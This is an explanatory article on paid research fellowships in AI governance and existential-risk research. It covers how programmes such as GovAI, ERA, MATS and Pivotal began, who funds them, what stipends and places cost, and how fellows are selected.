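# Research fellowships and stipends in AI governance and existential-risk research

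## What these fellowships are and how they spread

A research fellowship in AI governance or existential-risk research is a placement, usually paid, in which a person works under supervision for a few months. AI governance means research and practice on the laws, institutions and company rules that shape how AI is developed and used. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Small non-profits and a few university centres run these fellowships, largely on philanthropic money, hoping that some fellows will stay in the field.

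The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is one such organisation, with its main office in London. In its *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*, fellows work full-time in that office from 8 June to 28 August on a project of their choice, and receive £12,000 plus help with the cost of travelling there. They spend the first two weeks exploring the subject, then settle on a proposal with a supervisor from GovAI's staff or wider network, whom they meet every week. The result may be a report, a journal article, an op-ed or a blog post. GovAI also arranges seminars, question-and-answer sessions with experts and meetings where fellows comment on each other's drafts, and encourages fellows to talk to its staff about what to do next.

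### What sets a fellowship apart

The £12,000 is a stipend, a fixed sum that covers living costs, rather than a wage for hours worked. In practice the two are not always clearly separated. GovAI lists the stipend under a heading that begins with "Salary", and GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) includes seasonal fellows in its staff costs, along with visas and payroll taxes. A post whose title sounds like a fellowship can also be a salaried job. *Senior Research Scholar*, an advertisement for a research scholar post at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at the University of Oxford, describes a university job of 37.5 hours a week for 24 months, on a salary grade starting at £32,236 a year.

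Fellowships are most similar to internships. Interns mostly do what the host needs done, while a GovAI fellow picks the question, though many placements fall somewhere between. A doctoral scholarship lasts for years and leads to a degree. University of Oxford's *Future of Humanity Institute Scholarship Programme* promised full funding and office space to up to eight doctoral students starting in 2019–20. A course, often unpaid, teaches a syllabus and may involve no original project. GovAI's Policy Program is closer to a course than to a fellowship, since it consists of twelve weeks of guided self-study, workshops and seminars that people fit around a job or a degree. A grant to an independent researcher provides money but no supervisor, fixed dates or cohort (the group of fellows who go through one round together).

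Organisers want fellowships to produce research, but they also see them as field-building, which means increasing the number, skill and connections of people working on a subject. The organisers of a six-week summer programme at FHI wrote in *Review of FHI's Summer Research Fellowship 2020* that six weeks was a little too short for a research project. This did not concern them much, because they expected most of the value to come from changed career plans, new contacts and new skills. Their stated aim was to help young people do better things "from a longtermist perspective" than they would otherwise have done. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, and it motivated much of the early activity in this field. If the organisers were right about where the value lies, a list of fellows' publications is a poor measure of whether a programme worked.

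### Why a young field turned to fellowships

AI governance had very few jobs that people could train for in the ordinary way. GovAI (2018) described the field as in its infancy. GovAI's core team had seven researchers in 2019 and nine in 2020 (GovAI 2019, 2020). Lawyers and political scientists who wanted to move into the field could find hardly any university posts and few people able to supervise a thesis.

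A fellowship requires far fewer resources than a department. It needs a few months of money, a desk or a video link, and perhaps an hour a week from a mentor who knows the subject and supervises the fellow's project. Mentors need not work for the organisation that runs the programme. In 2020, FHI's organisers found 18 mentors for 24 of their fellows at six organisations, including OpenAI and a rival centre at Cambridge. After asking around informally, they believed that at least ten more people would have agreed to mentor a fellow working on the right topic. A handful of researchers at different institutions could therefore train far more newcomers than any one of those institutions could hire, and the newcomers could find out whether the work suited them before giving up another career for it.

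Donors made their own version of this argument. The charity adviser Founders Pledge reasoned in *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, its write-up of Stanford University's programme, that student training could create a "talent pipeline" into existential-risk work. It also conceded that results would come slowly and be difficult to measure. A programme can therefore expand for several years before anyone can know whether it works.

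### From Oxford to London and Washington

The Research Scholars Programme at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was an early and rather generous example of these fellowships. In its launch notice, FHI offered around six salaried two-year positions with a lot of freedom to explore, likely to start in October 2018. A large donation, which the university announced in the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute*, helped launch the programme. FHI advertised around eight places for a later intake, planned for spring 2021.

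The shorter summer format had a separate origin. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes using evidence to decide how to do good, ran a summer fellowship in 2018 and again in 2019, when it took 11 people. The charity then wanted to stop, and FHI took over the idea for 2020, running the fellowship remotely during the pandemic from 13 July to 24 August. Of the 27 fellows, 13 worked on AI governance, two on other policy questions, and the other 12 on biosecurity, technical AI safety or broad questions about humanity's future.

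Student groups were starting programmes at about the same time. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative began on 15 May 2020, according to *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. Two professors led it, and the president of the university's effective altruism group helped to design the summer programme. The plan was to fund 10 to 20 undergraduate projects, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020), and applicants had to find their own mentor and write a proposal. The two professors already taught a course on human extinction with about 100 students, so there was student interest before the initiative began. The proposals dealt mostly with climate change, along with nuclear policy and bioengineering, and AI was not yet the main subject.

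Programmes in Cambridge and Switzerland followed in 2021, and both have since changed their names. The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) advertised a paid, ten-week, in-person programme for summer 2022 and welcomed undergraduates. In 2023 the organisers renamed the programme ERA, which expected to have supported over 60 fellows by the end of that summer. The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative, CHERI (2023), ran an eight-week programme in Geneva and particularly wanted people interested in governance. A year later it became Pivotal Research (2024) and moved to London for what it called its fourth fellowship, which implies that the first was in 2021. By 2024 the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) was offering a similar ten-week summer programme on campus.

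These programmes used "existential risk" more loosely than philosophers do. CISAC, the Stanford centre that hosts the initiative, treats the term as interchangeable with "global catastrophic risk" in its 2026 call for applications, and includes anything that could cause civilisation to collapse, from nuclear war to climate change. Fellows at Cambridge could work on AI, biosecurity, climate or nuclear risk in 2023, but the programme is now called ERA:AI and concentrates on AI safety and governance.

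GovAI began as part of FHI. It dates its founding to about 2016, while the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* gives 2018. According to the same entry, GovAI became independent of Oxford in June 2021, and it announced its relaunch as a non-profit that October. Some kind of fellowship existed before the split, since GovAI said in its report for 2020 that it expected to take applications for one in spring 2021. GovAI reported that leaving the university gave it more flexibility in hiring, fundraising and programme development, and it planned to do more field-building. By 2022 it had three-month fellowships in summer and winter, according to its *Summer Fellowship 2022 Wrap Up* (2022).

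The fellowships then grew rapidly. In 2025 GovAI ran three cohorts instead of two, with the third in Washington, its first outside Britain. For 2026 it planned around 100 places across the two cities. It also added an Applied Track for projects other than traditional research, such as organising an event, because operations and communications staff were in short supply. Programmes elsewhere have begun to lead to new ones. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026), a personal directory of ways into the field, lists two that came out of the Generator Residency: a paid fellowship for senior security professionals and a Washington course for technical people who want to move into policy.

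### How many programmes and fellows there are

Nobody keeps a register of these fellowships. The best recent attempt at a total is *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a late-April review of published material on hiring and training. It contains three figures, which are not equally reliable.

The largest figure is a forecast that between 2,000 and 2,500 people will graduate from research fellowships in 2026. It comes from a discussion of technical posts, so it is not an estimate of the number of governance researchers. The author also warned that "research" in the underlying sources sometimes includes legal and policy work, so the boundary between technical and governance work is uncertain in both directions.

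The author identified roughly 15 to 20 governance and policy fellowships within the AI safety and existential-risk community. The count is approximate because some programmes take governance mentors only in certain rounds. The author also guessed that the number of people who finish these programmes each year is "in the mid-hundreds". If that means 500, each programme would have 25 to 33 fellows a year, about the size of FHI's 2020 cohort, so the guess is not absurd. GovAI's planned 100 places would then be about a fifth of the total. But the author had been around AI safety for only four months, and was less sure of the policy section than of any other.

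Organisations' counts of their own fellows are mostly firmer, but GovAI gives two figures for its three-month fellowship in 2025. The figure is 74 in the director's introduction to the annual report and 81 in the section on talent. The second fits the rest of the report better. GovAI describes it as a rise of 125% on the previous year, which implies 36 fellows in 2024, and describes the 100 places planned for 2026 as an increase of nearly 25%, which matches a base of 81 but not 74. The gap could come from people who started but did not finish. Either way, the programme roughly doubled in a year and took in about eight or nine times as many people as GovAI had core researchers in 2020.

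### Types of programme

Fellowships differ a good deal in cost and in who can take part. The table lists a few. MATS and Astra are mainly technical AI safety programmes. The details for MATS, Astra and ERA:AI come from Larkin's directory.

| Programme | Length | Time commitment | Place | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI seasonal fellowship | 3 months | Full-time | London or Washington | Research, or an applied project |
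| GovAI Policy Program | 12 weeks | Part-time | Remote | Guided study |
| FHI summer fellowship, 2020 | 6 weeks | Varied by fellow | Remote | Research |
| Stanford summer programme, 2026 | 10 weeks | Full-time | Stanford campus | Research |
| ERA:AI | 10 weeks | Full-time | Cambridge | Research |
| MATS | 12 weeks, with possible extension | Full-time | Berkeley or London | Technical research |
| Astra | 5 months | Full-time | Berkeley | Moving into AI safety work |

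People who join a full-time programme give up a wage or a summer job, so the stipend has to be large enough to live on in an expensive city. A part-time programme can pay little or nothing and still attract people who have another income. It is a better fit for a civil servant who wants to learn the subject than for a graduate who wants to change career.

In-person programmes involve visas, flights and office rent. GovAI can sponsor a three-month work visa, but it warns successful applicants that they will have to stay in the country where they apply while the visa is processed. Remote programmes avoid most of this and can take more people, as FHI's did in 2020, but FHI had to hold its opening session twice because of time zones. Fellows rated each part of the programme from −1 (harmful) to 2 (very valuable), and the shared online office scored 0.06. Mentoring scored 1.73 and introductions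 to FHI's researchers 1.67, so the parts that fellows valued most still worked well online. The organisers still thought that meeting in person would have been better for the group's culture and for making contacts.

Most programmes in the table have fellows do research, but some fellowships place people inside government. The US programme Horizon, for example, places fellows in Washington. GovAI's Research Scholars, who hold one-year visiting positions, can also go on secondment to bodies such as Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Some government posts require citizenship or a security clearance, which excludes many people whom a research fellowship could accept. By contrast, ERA's *About the Fellowship* lists no formal condition except a minimum age of 18.

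Every type of programme has to go through the same steps. A donor pays for places, and staff choose a few people from many applicants. A mentor, often a volunteer from another organisation, supervises each fellow, while operations staff work out how to legally pay a stipend to someone who may live in another country. The organisation accounts for the money to its donors and to the authorities. The fellows then find work in the field or return to what they did before, and over the years those who stay come to make up a large part of the field.

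## Who pays, and what a place costs

Much of the money for these fellowships comes through Coefficient Giving, a US grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It recommends grants, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, has paid many of them. AI companies have recently begun to pay for fellows too, at higher rates than the non-profits.

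### How money reaches a fellow

The simplest route is a grant from a foundation to the organisation that runs the programme. The funder's staff assess the organisation's proposal and set the amount, and the organisation then chooses the fellows. The funding commitment is usually short. Open Philanthropy's *Existential Risk Alliance Cambridge AI Fellowship* was a grant for a summer programme, and its *ERA AI Fellowships 2025* covered two fellowships and a conference. If the funder declines to renew, the organisation can normally finish paying the fellows it has already budgeted for, but it cannot recruit another cohort. Its permanent staff are less secure than the fellows, because their jobs depend on future rounds that nobody has yet agreed to fund.

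Some money passes through a second charity before reaching a programme. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives and pays out money for a project without its own charitable status. University programmes use a similar arrangement, even though universities can accept gifts themselves. In June 2022, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that works with university research groups, received $400,000 for Stanford's summer fellowship, according to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowships (2022)*. The University of Chicago's summer programme was funded by two grants totalling $380,800 in 2025, according to Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)*. The university received $244,728, which leaves $136,072 for BERI.

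MATS, the technical programme, has received grants both directly and through an intermediary. It received $3,382,029 directly in June 2024, according to Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*. Four months later, a charity called AI Safety Support received $709,567 to extend the same programme, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* (2026), an entry in a third-party copy of the funder's database. When a grant goes through an intermediary, the funder still decides the amount but the intermediary holds the money, so the programme depends on two organisations continuing to operate. Anyone who searches for grants under the programme's name will also miss part of its income.

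A funder can also skip the host and pay people directly. Through *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future*, Open Philanthropy planned to give individuals a total of about $1,766,373 over two years from February 2021, as flexible support for work or study. The total was an estimate because tuition costs and exchange rates could still change. The Long-Term Future Fund, a pool of donations with its own small committee of grantmakers, also makes grants to individuals. A funder that pays people directly has to judge each person itself instead of leaving that to a host. The recipient also carries more of the risk, because no programme manager is looking for the next grant. When the money runs out, the recipient has to win more funding or find a job.

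Companies pay for fellowships out of their own budgets and keep more control over the work. Anthropic says its mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor. For its economics and policy stream, its nearest equivalent to a governance fellowship, Anthropic (2026) asked for people who can take direction and contribute to the team's priorities without needing to pursue their own agenda. GovAI fellows, by contrast, choose their own research questions. Anthropic's fellowships last four months, with a possible extension, and the company has a reason to keep paying for them, since over 35% of past fellows later joined it full-time.

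OpenAI (2026) announced a newer fellowship, a pilot running from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, with a monthly stipend, computing resources and desks in Berkeley. A pilot does not commit the company to a second round, and its in-house safety teams have not lasted long. It disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026 after 16 months, according to TNW's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*. A fellowship costs less to continue than a department, but it is also easier to drop because the fellows' contracts end on their own.

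### The Cambridge programme, grant by grant

Open Philanthropy's series of grants to the Cambridge programme (first CERI, now ERA) shows how this funding works. The table gives the amounts as Open Philanthropy later revised them, with the original figure where both are known.

| Award | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | $509,543 | Summer research programme for students |
| January 2023 | £661,720 ($822,620) | Fellowship on existential risks |
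| January 2024 | £611,738 ($767,585), first listed as £809,000 | Summer fellowship on risks from advanced AI |
| 2025 | £1,876,458 ($2,344,072) | Two fellowships and a conference |

The first grant came from an Open Philanthropy call for projects that would enlarge the community of people who want to improve the long-term future. Open Philanthropy renewed its support ten months later and changed the amount of that second grant in April 2025. This list is incomplete, since there was a further grant in April 2024 and the programme had received nearly $750,000 by July 2022, according to the EA Forum, about $240,000 more than the March grant.

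Sources disagree on the size of the January 2024 grant. Good Ventures' *Existential Risk Alliance* gives £809,000, or $1,015,101. Open Philanthropy's own page had the same sum in pounds but converted it to $832,814, presumably by mistake, since that implies a rate of only $1.03 to the pound. Longterm Wiki's *Existential Risk Alliance — Cambridge AI Fellowship*, again a copy of the funder's database, gives a lower figure of £611,738 and notes that the amount changed in April 2025. The copy may be unreliable, but its dollar conversion uses the same rate as Good Ventures', about $1.2548 to the pound, so the lower figure looks like a genuine revision of the same entry.

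That revision cut the grant by 24%, and the funder gave no reason. The programme may have spent less than it planned, or some of the cost may have moved to another grant. An announced grant is therefore a poor guide to what a programme spent. The Cambridge programme's support rose every year on the original figures, but the revised January 2024 grant was smaller than the one before it. The April 2024 money may have made up the difference. Funding then roughly tripled for 2025, when the programme planned two fellowships.

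ERA expected to have supported more than 60 people by the end of summer 2023, counting its earlier cohorts. According to the EA Forum, Open Philanthropy's support up to December 2023 came to about $1.75 million, or roughly $29,000 per fellow. The Forum's running totals imply that the January 2023 grant was originally about $1 million. If the revised $822,620 is closer to what the programme kept, the cost falls to about $26,000 per fellow.

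Both figures understate the full cost in that they leave out money from other donors, volunteer mentors' time, and the wages fellows could have earned elsewhere. If the 2021 cohort had a different funder, the division also spreads the money over people it never supported, and the true cost per fellow would be higher. But an organisation can also spend part of a grant on things other than the fellowship, which would make the estimate too high. The estimate is good enough to rule out $5,000 or $100,000 a place, but it isn't much more precise than that.

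The cost per place under the 2025 grant depends even more on the number of fellows. It would be about £31,000 with two cohorts of 30 and about £23,000 with two cohorts of 40, in both cases before subtracting the cost of the conference.

### What fellows receive

Stipends are the part of the cost that programmes advertise, and they vary widely. GovAI's London stipend stays at £12,000 for the twelve weeks of winter 2027 (GovAI, *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*), and its Washington fellowship pays $21,000 over the same dates (GovAI, *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*). The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran a twelve-week fellowship in San Francisco in summer 2026 for scholars in fields such as economics and law, which it described as fully funded without giving an amount. Astra, a five-month programme in Berkeley run by the research centre Constellation, pays $8,400 a month (Constellation,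 *Astra Fellowship*). Constellation also handles recruitment for Anthropic's fellows.

| Programme | Stipend per week | Travel | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI London, winter 2027 | £1,000 | Support with the cost | None listed |
| GovAI Washington, winter 2027 | $1,750 | Support with the cost | None listed |
| ERA, summer 2026 | About £656 | Yes | Yes |
| ERA, winter 2027 | £1,000 | Yes | Unclear |
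| CAIS, summer 2026 | No amount given | Flights | Fellows pay to relocate |
| Astra, early 2026 | About $1,940 | None listed | None listed |
| Anthropic, 2026 | $3,850 or £2,310 | None listed | None listed |

Comparing the weekly figures alone can mislead, as ERA's two rows show. For summer 2026, Opportunities for Youth (2026), a listings site, advertised pay equivalent to £34,125 a year, or about £6,560 for ten weeks, plus free accommodation in Cambridge. For winter 2027, ERA announced a £10,000 stipend and did not list accommodation among the benefits. But its website promises lodging for the fellowship that starts in January 2027, so applicants would do well to ask whether housing is included. If fellows now have to find their own rooms, the extra £3,440 gives them about £344 a week towards rent, and they may be no better off. If ERA still houses them, the stipend is about half higher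 than before.

Anthropic's rate is more than twice GovAI's in either city. Over a full year, $3,850 a week would come to about $200,000, against $91,000 for GovAI in Washington. Anthropic looks for people with a strong technical background who can program fluently in Python, and the gap partly reflects the high salaries they could earn elsewhere. But Anthropic pays the same rate in its economics and policy stream. A researcher interested in AI's effects on employment could therefore have to choose between a company that pays $3,850 a week and a think tank that pays $1,750. Anthropic's London rate of £2,310 is worth less than its American rate, since the two would be equal only if a pound were worth $1.67.

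Some applicants cannot choose between Anthropic and GovAI on stipend alone, because GovAI's London office sponsors visas for its fellows and Anthropic does not. In Washington, GovAI may adjust its standard terms for people who could not otherwise afford to take part, and it sometimes lets congressional staff or think-tank researchers join part-time for part of the stipend.

### The rest of the cost

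Beyond the stipend, a place has other costs, for which programmes rarely give separate figures. Travel costs depend on how far away the fellow lives. Housing can be a large expense where a programme provides it. If the change in ERA's stipend does reflect rent, a room in Cambridge costs about half as much as the summer 2026 stipend.

The cost of office space is hard to assign to individual fellows. GovAI gives its fellows a desk and lunch on weekdays. Adding a desk costs very little if the room has space, but a great deal if the organisation has to rent another floor. Constellation's building has more than 300 visitors a week, so its rent covers many users besides Astra's fellows, and any figure for the fellows' share would depend on how an accountant divided it.

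Supervision may be the most valuable part of a fellowship, and many programmes pay almost nothing for it. A mentor who meets a fellow for an hour a week spends about 12 hours in meetings over a GovAI fellowship, plus time reading drafts. When the mentor works elsewhere, the other employer pays for those hours or the mentor volunteers them. Some of GovAI's supervisors are its own staff, so it pays for part of the supervision itself. Anthropic's own researchers mentor its fellows. The researchers' time is probably worth a good deal more than the fellows' stipends, but the company has not put a figure on it.

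A programme also pays the people who run it. ERA has research managers who help fellows with their projects and a community manager who organises weekly social events, and it typically holds more than 30 events in ten weeks. Selection costs money too. GovAI pays applicants to complete a work test in the second round, including those who never become fellows. The cost of selecting each fellow rises with the number of serious candidates per place.

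Technical programmes also pay for computing, which governance programmes mostly do not. Anthropic's fellows and Astra's empirical researchers each receive about $15,000 a month for it. For an Astra fellow that comes to $75,000 over five months, on top of a $42,000 stipend. An Anthropic fellow on the US rate receives about $61,600 over sixteen weeks and about $60,000 more for computing, so the place costs over $120,000, excluding mentoring and office space. Astra lists no computing budget for fellows in strategy and governance. Anyone using the cost of technical places to estimate the cost of governance places therefore has to adjust for computing, which can cost more than the stipend.

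### The cost of one more fellow

The most quoted price for a place comes from MATS. When the programme was raising money for 2026, Ryan Kidd wrote on its behalf that each additional fellow costs $40,800. This marginal cost excludes expenses MATS would have with or without that fellow, such as the director's salary.

Suppose a programme has fixed costs of *F* a year and spends an extra *v* on each of its *n* fellows. One more fellow costs *v*, while the average cost per fellow is *v* + *F*/*n*. MATS supports 100 fellows twice a year, so *n* is 200. If each extra fellow cost $40,800 and fixed costs were $4 million a year, a number chosen for illustration, the average place would cost $60,800. With 240 fellows a year, the average would fall to about $57,500, while the cost of an extra fellow would stay the same.

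Real costs do not rise in proportion to the number of fellows. Kidd wanted to expand the summer and winter rounds from 100 fellows to 120 each, which would cost about $1.6 million for the 40 extra places at the stated price. He also wanted to add an autumn round. That would probably need more staff and office space, so it would raise some costs that stay fixed when MATS adds 20 people to a summer round. Kidd gave a single price and did not break it down.

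The marginal cost is the relevant figure for a donor considering adding money to a programme that already has its core funding, and Kidd was addressing donors in roughly that position. A foundation deciding whether a programme should exist needs the average cost, because closing the programme would also save the fixed costs. A fundraiser would naturally quote the marginal cost, which is lower. Neither figure is the cost of adding one more researcher to the field, since some fellows leave and others would have joined without help.

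MATS lasts 12 weeks before any extension, so its marginal cost of $40,800 works out at $3,400 a week. The Cambridge estimate of $26,000 to $29,000 was for programmes of eight to ten weeks, or between $2,600 and $3,600 a week. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because Cambridge's is an average and they come from different continents, several years apart. Still, a full-time place with a stipend and an office seems to cost a few thousand dollars a week. The stipend may be only half of that. GovAI's Washington stipend of $21,000, for example, would be just over half of MATS's $40,800.

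### Reliance on one funder

The grants alone do not show what share of a programme's income comes from Coefficient Giving, because the programme's total income is also needed. For example, the two grants to MATS in June 2024 would pay for about 83 fellows at the current marginal cost, fewer than MATS now takes in a single round. The rounds may have been smaller and cheaper then, or other donors may have covered much of the cost. Kidd said only that MATS was "well-funded by Coefficient Giving".

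Open Philanthropy has funded the Cambridge, Stanford, MATS and Chicago programmes. Chicago received $285,000 in May 2023, according to Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program*, two years before the pair of grants in 2025. Open Philanthropy also gave GovAI $441,613 for field-building in February 2025. With the revised Cambridge figures, these grants total just over $10 million from 2022 to 2025. The real total is higher, since Chicago also received support in June 2022 and June 2024.

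This concentration could make the programmes fragile. Most of the grants pay for a round or two, so each programme has to go back to the same donor every year or so. If Coefficient Giving changed its strategy or had less to give, several programmes would lose money at once and compete for the same few alternative donors. A programme that lost its dominant funder might be unable to run a cohort, whereas a programme with five unrelated funders could lose one of them and still run a smaller cohort.

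Funders can withdraw suddenly. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk and also funds research, will take no fellowship applications in autumn 2026 while it reassesses the programme's direction, according to its *Fellowships* page. It has no timeline for reopening. The pause affects doctoral fellowships on AI governance between the US and China, as well as technical fellowships for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. These are academic awards, not placements of a few months. Someone who had arranged a doctorate around the autumn deadline now has no date to wait for. The institute paused the fellowships even though it praises its past fellows in the same notice.

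Fellowships depend on Coefficient Giving for mentors as well as money. Of the 34 strategy and governance mentors whom Constellation lists for Astra, 13 work at Coefficient Giving. MATS offers places on the funder's technical AI safety team, where fellows act as junior grantmakers and help investigate grants. That team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. Fellows gain supervisors who know the field unusually well. But a fellow who thinks the funder has its priorities wrong may be reporting to one of its staff, and may need its money for the next job.

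The reply is that far fewer of these programmes would exist without a specialist funder. Open Philanthropy had asked for projects of the kind Cambridge proposed. Its 2025 grants to Chicago also came out of a public request, this time for work that builds capacity to deal with risks from advanced AI. Most donors would have found these programmes hard to support because the results are slow and uncertain, as even Founders Pledge acknowledged. A funder with its own staff in the field can judge an application from a small student group, and can renew a grant before there is much evidence that the first one worked.

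This is a convincing account of how the programmes began, although Stanford's started with two professors and an existing course, so the funder did not create all of the interest. It is less convincing as a defence of relying on the same donor for years afterwards, because a programme that has run for five summers has alumni and a record to show other donors. MATS was sensible to look for other money while it was still well funded.

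Companies are the largest new source. More than 200 people have been Anthropic fellows since early 2025. If each had received the current US rate for sixteen weeks, the stipends alone would have come to about $12 million, more than all the Coefficient Giving grants above combined. The actual sum probably differed because some fellows worked in Britain or Canada and rates may have changed. But most of the money has gone to technical work, and it supports the company's own programme. A governance organisation studying whether AI companies keep their safety promises would have good reason to hesitate before taking their money.

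## How fellows are chosen and supervised

### From application to offer

GovAI takes several months to choose a cohort. Everyone submits a written application, and GovAI then asks some applicants to take an automated test of abstract reasoning, which lasts about 20 minutes, to qualify for the second round. For the London fellowship that starts on 18 January 2027, GovAI planned its work test for August, interviews for September and final decisions for October.

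In the second round, applicants complete the paid work test remotely. The last round is a remote interview with reference checks. The reference checks may be new, since GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2026* mentions only an interview at that point. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* lists the same rounds.

Each round takes GovAI more staff time per applicant than the one before. A computer can mark hundreds of reasoning tests, but someone has to read each work test and hold each interview. But the reasoning test is the least like the job, so a good policy writer who does badly at abstract puzzles could be rejected before GovAI has set them a research task.

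GovAI looks for clear and even-handed research, relevant expertise, judgement and "team fit". Judgement here means being able to choose between research directions and guess which ones are feasible. Team fit covers openness to criticism, comfort with uncertainty and a serious interest in a career in AI governance. GovAI does not require a degree, but it expects most promising candidates to have experience in graduate study, research or policy work. The call for winter 2026 listed history, sociology, philosophy and law among the relevant disciplines. The call for 2027 instead lists cybersecurity, biosecurity, China studies and risk management. Neither list is exhaustive, but GovAI seems to want more people who already know a particular problem well.

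MATS, the mainly technical programme, leaves more of the decision to mentors. For winter 2027, it asks for two long written answers and a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants to the empirical track, whose fellows run experiments, may then have to take a coding assessment of three to five hours. Policy and governance applicants go on without this step to choose "streams", which are one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. Mentors interview the applicants who interest them, often set their own tests, and rank the ones they want. Applicants also rank the streams, and a matching process produces a single offer.

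MATS's *Frequently asked questions* compares this to applying to PhD supervisors. Mentors can disagree considerably about the same person. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant from 2024 describes interviews with 12 of the 40 mentors. Five offered a place, and the other seven decided against it after seeing much the same record.

### Acceptance rates

Pivotal says it typically accepts around 3% of applicants. It does not give the number of applications, but 3% would mean roughly 830 for its summer 2026 cohort of about 25 fellows. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025.

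The detailed figures on MATS's applicants come from MATS (2026), a set of 31 short analyses dated 10 May 2026. The analyses have no named author and are not on MATS's website, so it is unclear whether MATS approved them for publication. The writer evidently had access to internal records, including mentors' ratings of fellows, and makes recommendations for the next selection round. A remark about saving a bug to "project memory" suggests that an AI assistant did some of the work. The cohort size they give for summer 2026 matches MATS's *Summer 2026*, which announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors, but the writer describes that cohort as having just started, although MATS had scheduled it for June. The data are probably genuine, but nobody has publicly vouched for them.

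MATS's acceptance rate depends heavily on who counts as an applicant. MATS reported in autumn 2025 that its summer cohort had 98 researchers. An acceptance rate of 4.3% implies that about 2,300 people started an application. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that only 1,454 completed one, and the rate among them was 6.7%.

| Round | Fellows or offers | Applications | Rate |
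|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2024–25 | 77 | 878 completed | 8.8% |
| MATS, summer 2025 | 98 | About 2,300 begun | 4.3% |
| MATS, summer 2025 | 98 | 1,454 completed | 6.7% |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 126 offers | 2,203 | 5.7% |
| Pivotal, summer 2026 | About 25 | About 830, implied | About 3% |

It is hard to say whether MATS became more or less selective between 2025 and 2026. The 5.7% rate falls between the two 2025 rates, and MATS reorganised its application stages in the meantime, so "completed" may not mean the same thing in both years.

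A lower acceptance rate also doesn't necessarily mean a higher bar. Pivotal grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. If applications grew in proportion and the new applicants were about as good as the old ones, both the rate and the bar would stay the same. The bar can even fall when the rate does. Suppose 500 people apply for 15 places and 30 of them are strong. The programme accepts 3% and has room for only half of the strong applicants. The next year 2,000 people apply for 38 places, but only 40 are strong. The rate drops to 1.9%, but the programme now has room for nearly every strong applicant.

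Pivotal offers $1,000 to anyone who recommends a person it later accepts, which it would have little reason to do if it already had far more excellent applicants than places. There is also no sign in mentors' ratings of MATS fellows that admission standards have risen, since the average stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in four cohorts from summer 2024 to winter 2026. The ratings are weak evidence, because mentors may compare fellows with others in the same cohort rather than with those of two years earlier.

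The acceptance rates of single programmes also overstate how hard it is to get into at least one. If the same 1,000 people applied to five programmes with 30 places each, every programme would accept 3% of them, but 15% would end up with a place.

### Whether an application is worth the time

Pivotal does not want the 3% to put people off, and it has published a calculator to help them decide. The calculator treats an application as a bet:

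Expected value = *p* × (*F* + *I* − *A*) + *V* − *h* × *w*

Here *p* is the chance of acceptance, *F* the stipend, and *I* the value the applicant puts on everything else about the fellowship, such as contacts and a start in a new field. *A* is what they would earn otherwise. *V* is a small allowance, set at £10, for what people learn by applying. The cost is the number of hours, *h*, times the value of an hour, *w*.

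One of Pivotal's hypothetical applicants is an undergraduate with a 2% chance of getting a place. The stipend is £7,500, she values the other benefits at £8,000, and she would otherwise earn £3,000 from part-time work. A place would therefore leave her £12,500 better off, and 2% of that is £250. After adding the £10 and subtracting four hours at £20 each, her expected gain from applying is £180. She should apply as long as her chance is above about 0.6%.

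The other applicant has a job that would pay £16,000 over the same period. He values the other benefits at £10,000, so a place would make him only £1,500 better off. Even with a 10% chance of getting a place, an application that takes three hours at £60 an hour has an expected value of −£20. If he can finish in two hours, it rises to £40.

The professional is five times as likely as the undergraduate to be accepted but still does worse, because the result depends mostly on *I*, which nobody can measure. If he valued the other benefits at £8,500 instead of £10,000, a place would be worth nothing extra to him, and applying would not be worthwhile however likely he was to be accepted. The calculation also assumes that people would otherwise have spent the hours on leisure or paid work, but a job-hunter might have spent them on another application with better odds.

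Applying looks less worthwhile for the field as a whole than for an individual applicant, because whoever wins a place usually displaces someone else. Pivotal shortened its form for summer 2026, so the main part takes most people under an hour and each mentor's section takes 15 to 30 minutes. If 830 people each spend two hours on the form, they spend about 66 hours per available place, before any interviews or work tests.

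### How well applications predict performance

In its summer 2026 round, MATS for the first time reviewed applications centrally before mentors saw them. An AI model screened the applications and scored those that passed. In the empirical track, research skills made up half of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. Only the highest scorers reached the mentors. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers across all tracks.

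| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached mentors' review | 804 | 36.5% |
| Received a test, interview or ranking from at least one stream | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

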